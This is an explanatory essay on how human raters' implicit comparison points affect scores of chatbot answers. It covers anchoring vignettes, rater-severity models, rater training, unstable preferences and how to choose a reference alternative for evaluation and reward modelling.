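An older survey method, the self-anchoring scale, asks people for the best and worst examples they can think of, then has them rate something on a scale between the two. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, object that this often makes answers less reliable, and that the scores still aren't comparable if people know different examples. But researchers studying reference alternatives want to find those differences. If a rater describes a solicitor's letter as the best possible reply to the tenant, they learn more about the rater's comparison than they would from a 5 alone.

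### Changing the comparison at random

Researchers could use an experiment to learn which comparison raters make, even if the raters don't know themselves. They could tell one group to compare the answer the tenant got with an ideal answer, a second with a housing lawyer's and a third with a typical chatbot's, and give a fourth group no comparison. If the fourth group's scores resemble those of another group, that suggests both groups made the same comparison. Grant and Kahneman's experiment with past test scores had this design, and Dandekar and colleagues' driving study did something similar by changing what people believed about a car.

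An average score alone can hide which comparison raters used. Suppose the fourth group gives the tenant's answer an average of 3, which is its score against a lawyer's answer under the simple scoring rule. Everyone may have thought of a lawyer, but the average would also be 3 if 60% thought of the ideal and gave a 1, and 40% thought of a typical chatbot and gave a 6 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3). The individual scores would cluster around 3 in the first case and split between 1 and 6 in the second.

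Even a close match shows only that an instruction reproduces the scores. Raters who are strict for some other reason might give the same scores as people who compare the responses with a lawyer's.

### Repeating items

Researchers can also show raters the same answer twice. If the score changes, the researchers know that something shifted, but not what. They learn more if they control which answers come before it each time, for example by showing the tenant's answer once after weak answers and once after strong ones.

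Opinion surveys give a baseline for how often people change their answers. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice within a survey, with other questions in between. The question was usually a choice between options described by lists of attributes. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random.

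Jenke and King then tested whether the preceding question caused the changes by bringing different considerations to mind. Some people got an identical question before both showings, which should have made them more consistent, but it made almost no difference. If chatbot raters are similar, the preceding item explains little of their inconsistency. The result is weaker evidence about comparisons drawn from long-term memory, because a single preceding question may not control them.

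### Anchoring vignettes

When people use a rating scale differently, survey researchers can make their scores comparable with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people. Respondents rate their own situation, then rate several of these fictional people on the same scale. Bauhoff's *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* gives an example from a health survey, in which people who had rated their own mobility also rated that of Paul, an athlete who runs 20 km twice a week. Paul's mobility is the same whoever rates it, so if two people rate him differently, they are probably using the scale differently.

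King and colleagues recode each person's rating of themselves by its position among that person's own ratings of the vignettes. With two vignettes, rated z₁ and z₂ from lower to higher, a rating y becomes

C = 1 if y < z₁, 2 if y = z₁, 3 if z₁ < y < z₂, 4 if y = z₂, and 5 if y > z₂.

Each additional vignette adds two categories. If someone gives two vignettes the same rating or puts them in an unusual order, the rule may give a range for C instead of a single value.

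The correction can reverse a conclusion. King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. After the correction, the Mexicans had more. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below a fictional man who couldn't vote, thought nobody in government cared and suffered in silence.

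For chatbot ratings, the vignettes could be fixed answers that every rater scores. Suppose two raters both give the tenant's answer a 3. The first thinks it is worth 6 and has a lawyer's answer in mind. The second thinks it is worth only 3, perhaps because they distrust the advice, and has a typical chatbot's answer in mind. Both then score a real chatbot answer worth 4 and a real lawyer's answer worth 7:

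| | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tenant's answer | 3 | 3 |
| Score for the typical chatbot's answer | 1 | 4 |
| Score for the lawyer's answer | 4 | 7 |
| Recoded score | 3 (between the two) | 1 (below both) |

Both raters gave the tenant's answer a 3, but they disagreed widely about its quality. If scores have equal steps and no random error, researchers can also calculate (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁), which puts the typical chatbot's answer at 0 and the lawyer's at 1. The tenant's answer is then (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.67 for the first rater and (3 − 4) / (7 − 4) = −0.33 for the second. These values correspond to qualities of 6 and 3, so the calculation recovers what each rater thought of the answer.

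The table may also show what each rater was comparing responses with, because the simple rule gives the reference alternative a 4. The first rater gave a 4 to the lawyer's answer, and the second to the chatbot's. But a rater who just dislikes giving high marks could give the same scores as the first.

The method needs two assumptions, which King and colleagues call response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means a person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the thing of interest. It fails if raters compare a refusal with other refusals but compare the fixed answers with a lawyer's. Vignette equivalence means people perceive each vignette the same way, apart from random error. It fails if a layperson can't tell that the lawyer's answer cites the right law. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* reports that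 how different groups interpret vignettes remains a challenge, even when pictures replace text.

The fixed answers also become part of the comparison set, so seeing them could change later scores. King and colleagues recommend that people rate themselves before they see any vignettes, and raters could likewise score the tenant's answer first. To save money, developers could ask only some raters to score the fixed answers. King and colleagues describe a statistical model that uses such a subsample to estimate how different kinds of people use the scale.

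### Adjusting for strict raters

When raters have scored some of the same answers, researchers can estimate how strict each one is without adding any vignettes. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing:

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ.

Here θ is the answer's quality, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ is the rater's severity. The threshold τₖ describes how readily this rater moves from a score of k − 1 to k, which helps identify raters who stick to the middle of the scale. If one rater's severity is one unit higher than another's, the more severe rater's odds of giving a 5 instead of a 4 are about 2.7 times lower.

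Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the statistical model to 15 people's ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, including several AI models and human writers. A model trained without human feedback had the highest raw average among the AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of it and of the human-written summaries. One of the two had received scores from an unusually severe rater who favoured the middle of the scale. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, and the new ranking is tentative because many summaries had only one rater and they had to fit the statistical model to each source separately.

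A rater who always compares answers with a lawyer's would have a high ρ, and so would one who is simply harsh. The adjustment works for both, so researchers don't need to know which kind of rater they have. It works less well if a rater compares legal advice with a lawyer's and greetings with a typical chatbot's, because no single severity value describes that rater. Raters' work must also overlap. If one group scores only legal answers and another only greetings, researchers can't tell whether low legal scores come from strict raters or poor answers.

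Written explanations can add information that scores lack. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge how completely an answer covered the relevant information in a news article. The workers chose one of four labels, such as "missing minor", and explained why. GPT-4 then converted each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100, using a rubric that deducted 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and more for serious gaps.

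On 145 judgments, GPT-4's scores with the rubric differed by an average of 8.1 points from the mean of three experts' conversions, compared with 10.1 points when each label had a fixed number and 12.9 when GPT-4 had no rubric. Agreement between the workers hardly changed (0.33 before and 0.32 after), so the conversion gave finer scores without removing real disagreement. Developers can write the rubric after people have finished rating, so they could adjust for a comparison that the explanations mention. They can't adjust for it if a rater thinks of a lawyer but never mentions one, and Wu's experiment shows that some explanations are invented.

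### Getting raters to use a chosen comparison

Developers can try to control which comparison raters use from the start, instead of correcting for a hidden one afterwards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether people can learn to judge by a particular formula, either partial return (the points scored so far) or regret (the shortfall from the best possible driving). They used a delivery game like the one in Knox and colleagues' study.

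In one experiment, people saw each path's partial return or regret next to it but weren't told to use the figure. In another, people learned to calculate one of these quantities, practiced with feedback and then answered a question worded to match it. Some of them learned in the delivery game and then judged paths in a new game with a spaceship. The lightest intervention changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

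| Intervention | Target | People with and without it | Choices that fitted the target, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% and 75.3% |
| Displaying the figure | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% and 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% and 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% and 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% and 86.3% |
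| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% and 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% and 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% and 68.7% |

Displaying the figure had reliable effects for both targets, and so did training in the same game. Training carried over to the new game only for partial return, and changing the question also worked only for that target. When some of the game's moves were unpredictable, new questions did not reliably move people towards their targets. The statistical tests counted choices instead of people, so a few unusual participants in groups of 9 or 10 could have made a large difference.

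Regret may have left less room for improvement because people's choices already fitted it fairly well. It was also harder to learn. In the experiment with the new game, people trained on regret reported more difficulty focusing throughout the study than people trained on partial return. But in the original game, people agreed more with the regret rule (6.3 out of 7) than with the partial return rule (4.2), so training can get people to apply a rule they only partly accept. Training doesn't guarantee a better reward function either. In the original game, the choices of people trained on partial return produced comparatively poor ones.

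Chatbot developers can't show raters an answer's true quality, because that is what they want to find out. They can instead train raters or change the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered asking which path an expert would be more likely to take, but chose a different wording. A question that names a housing lawyer might work better than an abstract question about decision-making, and showing raters the lawyer's answer might work better still. Grant and Kahneman's instructions had large effects on students who could see both standards on the page.

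### When there may be no stable preference

These methods assume that raters have an opinion about the answer and that the comparison only changes how they express it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often false. Of the 44 cases in which someone scored the same exchange inconsistently, they judged that 25 reflected no real preference. In another 14, people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

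Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. The more consistent half of the annotators gave higher harm ratings on average, so filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts.

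The flipped verdicts show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. People who rate nearly everything as very harmful have little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

People's choices between chatbot answers also change when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people made 75 comparisons in total and preferred the same answer three days later in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences to build their reward model, but with so few comparisons, the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

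People in Wu's swap experiment may have had a real preference even though they defended answers they had rejected. The explanation page didn't show both answers, so they may have forgotten which unfamiliar text they had picked. A separate experiment shows why developers might not notice unreliable choices. When Wu reversed 10% of the preferences used to train a small reward model, the model's accuracy in predicting choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers.

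Unstable answers can still be informative. Jenke and King argue that people who change their answers can still have preferences, and attribute much of the change to randomness in how people decide. In one experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better candidate, then asked them to vote for four offices. Voting for A every time was the best strategy, but about 45% of people split their votes.

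A simple calculation shows how much information might remain. If someone picks answer A with probability p each time, the chance of making the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.8, that comes to 68%, the same as the repeat agreement above. If nine people each independently choose the better answer 80% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. (Real raters could also call the answers about the same, and p surely varies from pair to pair.)

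Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this reply. They count preferring A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. They make exceptions for people who have no preference and for choices that depend on wording, order or other features that a reward model shouldn't learn. Averaging doesn't help if most raters are influenced in the same direction.

Unstable ratings are a more hopeful case when they come from a shifting reference alternative. An answer can be worse than a lawyer's and better than a typical chatbot's, so a low score and a high score can both be correct. They seem to conflict only because nobody recorded the comparison. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) offers a related explanation for unstable opinions: people hold several conflicting considerations and answer according to whichever is active at the time.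 Researchers could test this on chatbot ratings by having people score the same answers twice and naming the comparison for half of them. If the two scores agreed more closely in that half, shifting comparisons would explain some of the instability. Jenke and King's experiment with repeated preceding questions is a reason not to expect a large improvement.

### Choosing a comparison for the purpose

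Developers who track progress over several years need a comparison that doesn't change. A typical chatbot's answer is a poor choice because it improves along with the models. A fixed set of experts' answers works until chatbots nearly always beat them. The case for a written ideal is strongest here, because it leaves room for improvement even after models outperform experts, as they have on HealthBench Professional. If the rubric for the tenant's question turns out to omit an important law, the developers should add it and regrade the old answers.

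A company choosing between two chatbots can show raters both chatbots' answers side by side, which removes most of the effect of an imagined alternative. If it already uses a chatbot, it should include that one's answers too, because that is what it would give up by switching. Raters should also be able to reject all the answers, or the company might choose the better of two unsuitable chatbots.

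The best comparison for training depends on how good the answers are. Suppose an early model gives the tenant answers worth 2 and 3. Under the simple rule, both get the lowest score of 1 when compared with an ideal worth 9, so the reward model can't learn which is better. They get a 2 and a 3 when compared with a typical answer worth 4. Suppose a later model gives answers worth 8 and 8.5. Both get the maximum of 7 when compared with the same typical answer, but they get 3 and 3.5 when compared with the ideal, if the scale allows half points.

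Comparing a response with the model's typical output makes the most sense when developers use feedback immediately, as in the COACH algorithm, because raters can then reward any improvement on what the model currently does. If developers store scores and reuse them, raters need a fixed comparison, at least for all answers to the same prompt. When developers can show raters two answers, asking which is better avoids much of this difficulty.

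Whether an answer is good enough to use depends on what it would replace, so an expert's answer is the natural comparison when people would rely on the chatbot instead of an expert. But matching an expert may not be enough. In Wadhwa and colleagues' study, crowdworkers rated 70% of human experts' answers complete, compared with 81% of GPT-4's. Legal advice therefore also needs to meet fixed requirements, such as giving the correct deadline.

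Many tenants can't afford a lawyer, so for them the outside option is a better comparison. If they would otherwise read a charity's web page worth 5, the chatbot's answer, worth 6, is an improvement even though a lawyer's would be worth 7. This comparison also suits judgments of harm, but raters need to know what the user would otherwise have found or done.

Developers can use more than one comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting preferences under more than one formula because each can reveal something different. Judging a lottery by partial return shows that winning is better than losing, while judging it by regret shows that buying a ticket was a mistake. Similarly, one group of raters could compare the answer the tenant received with a lawyer's and give it a 3, while another group compares it with the charity's page and gives it a 5. If the dataset records which comparison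 each group used, the developer would learn that the chatbot helps people who have no lawyer but shouldn't replace one.
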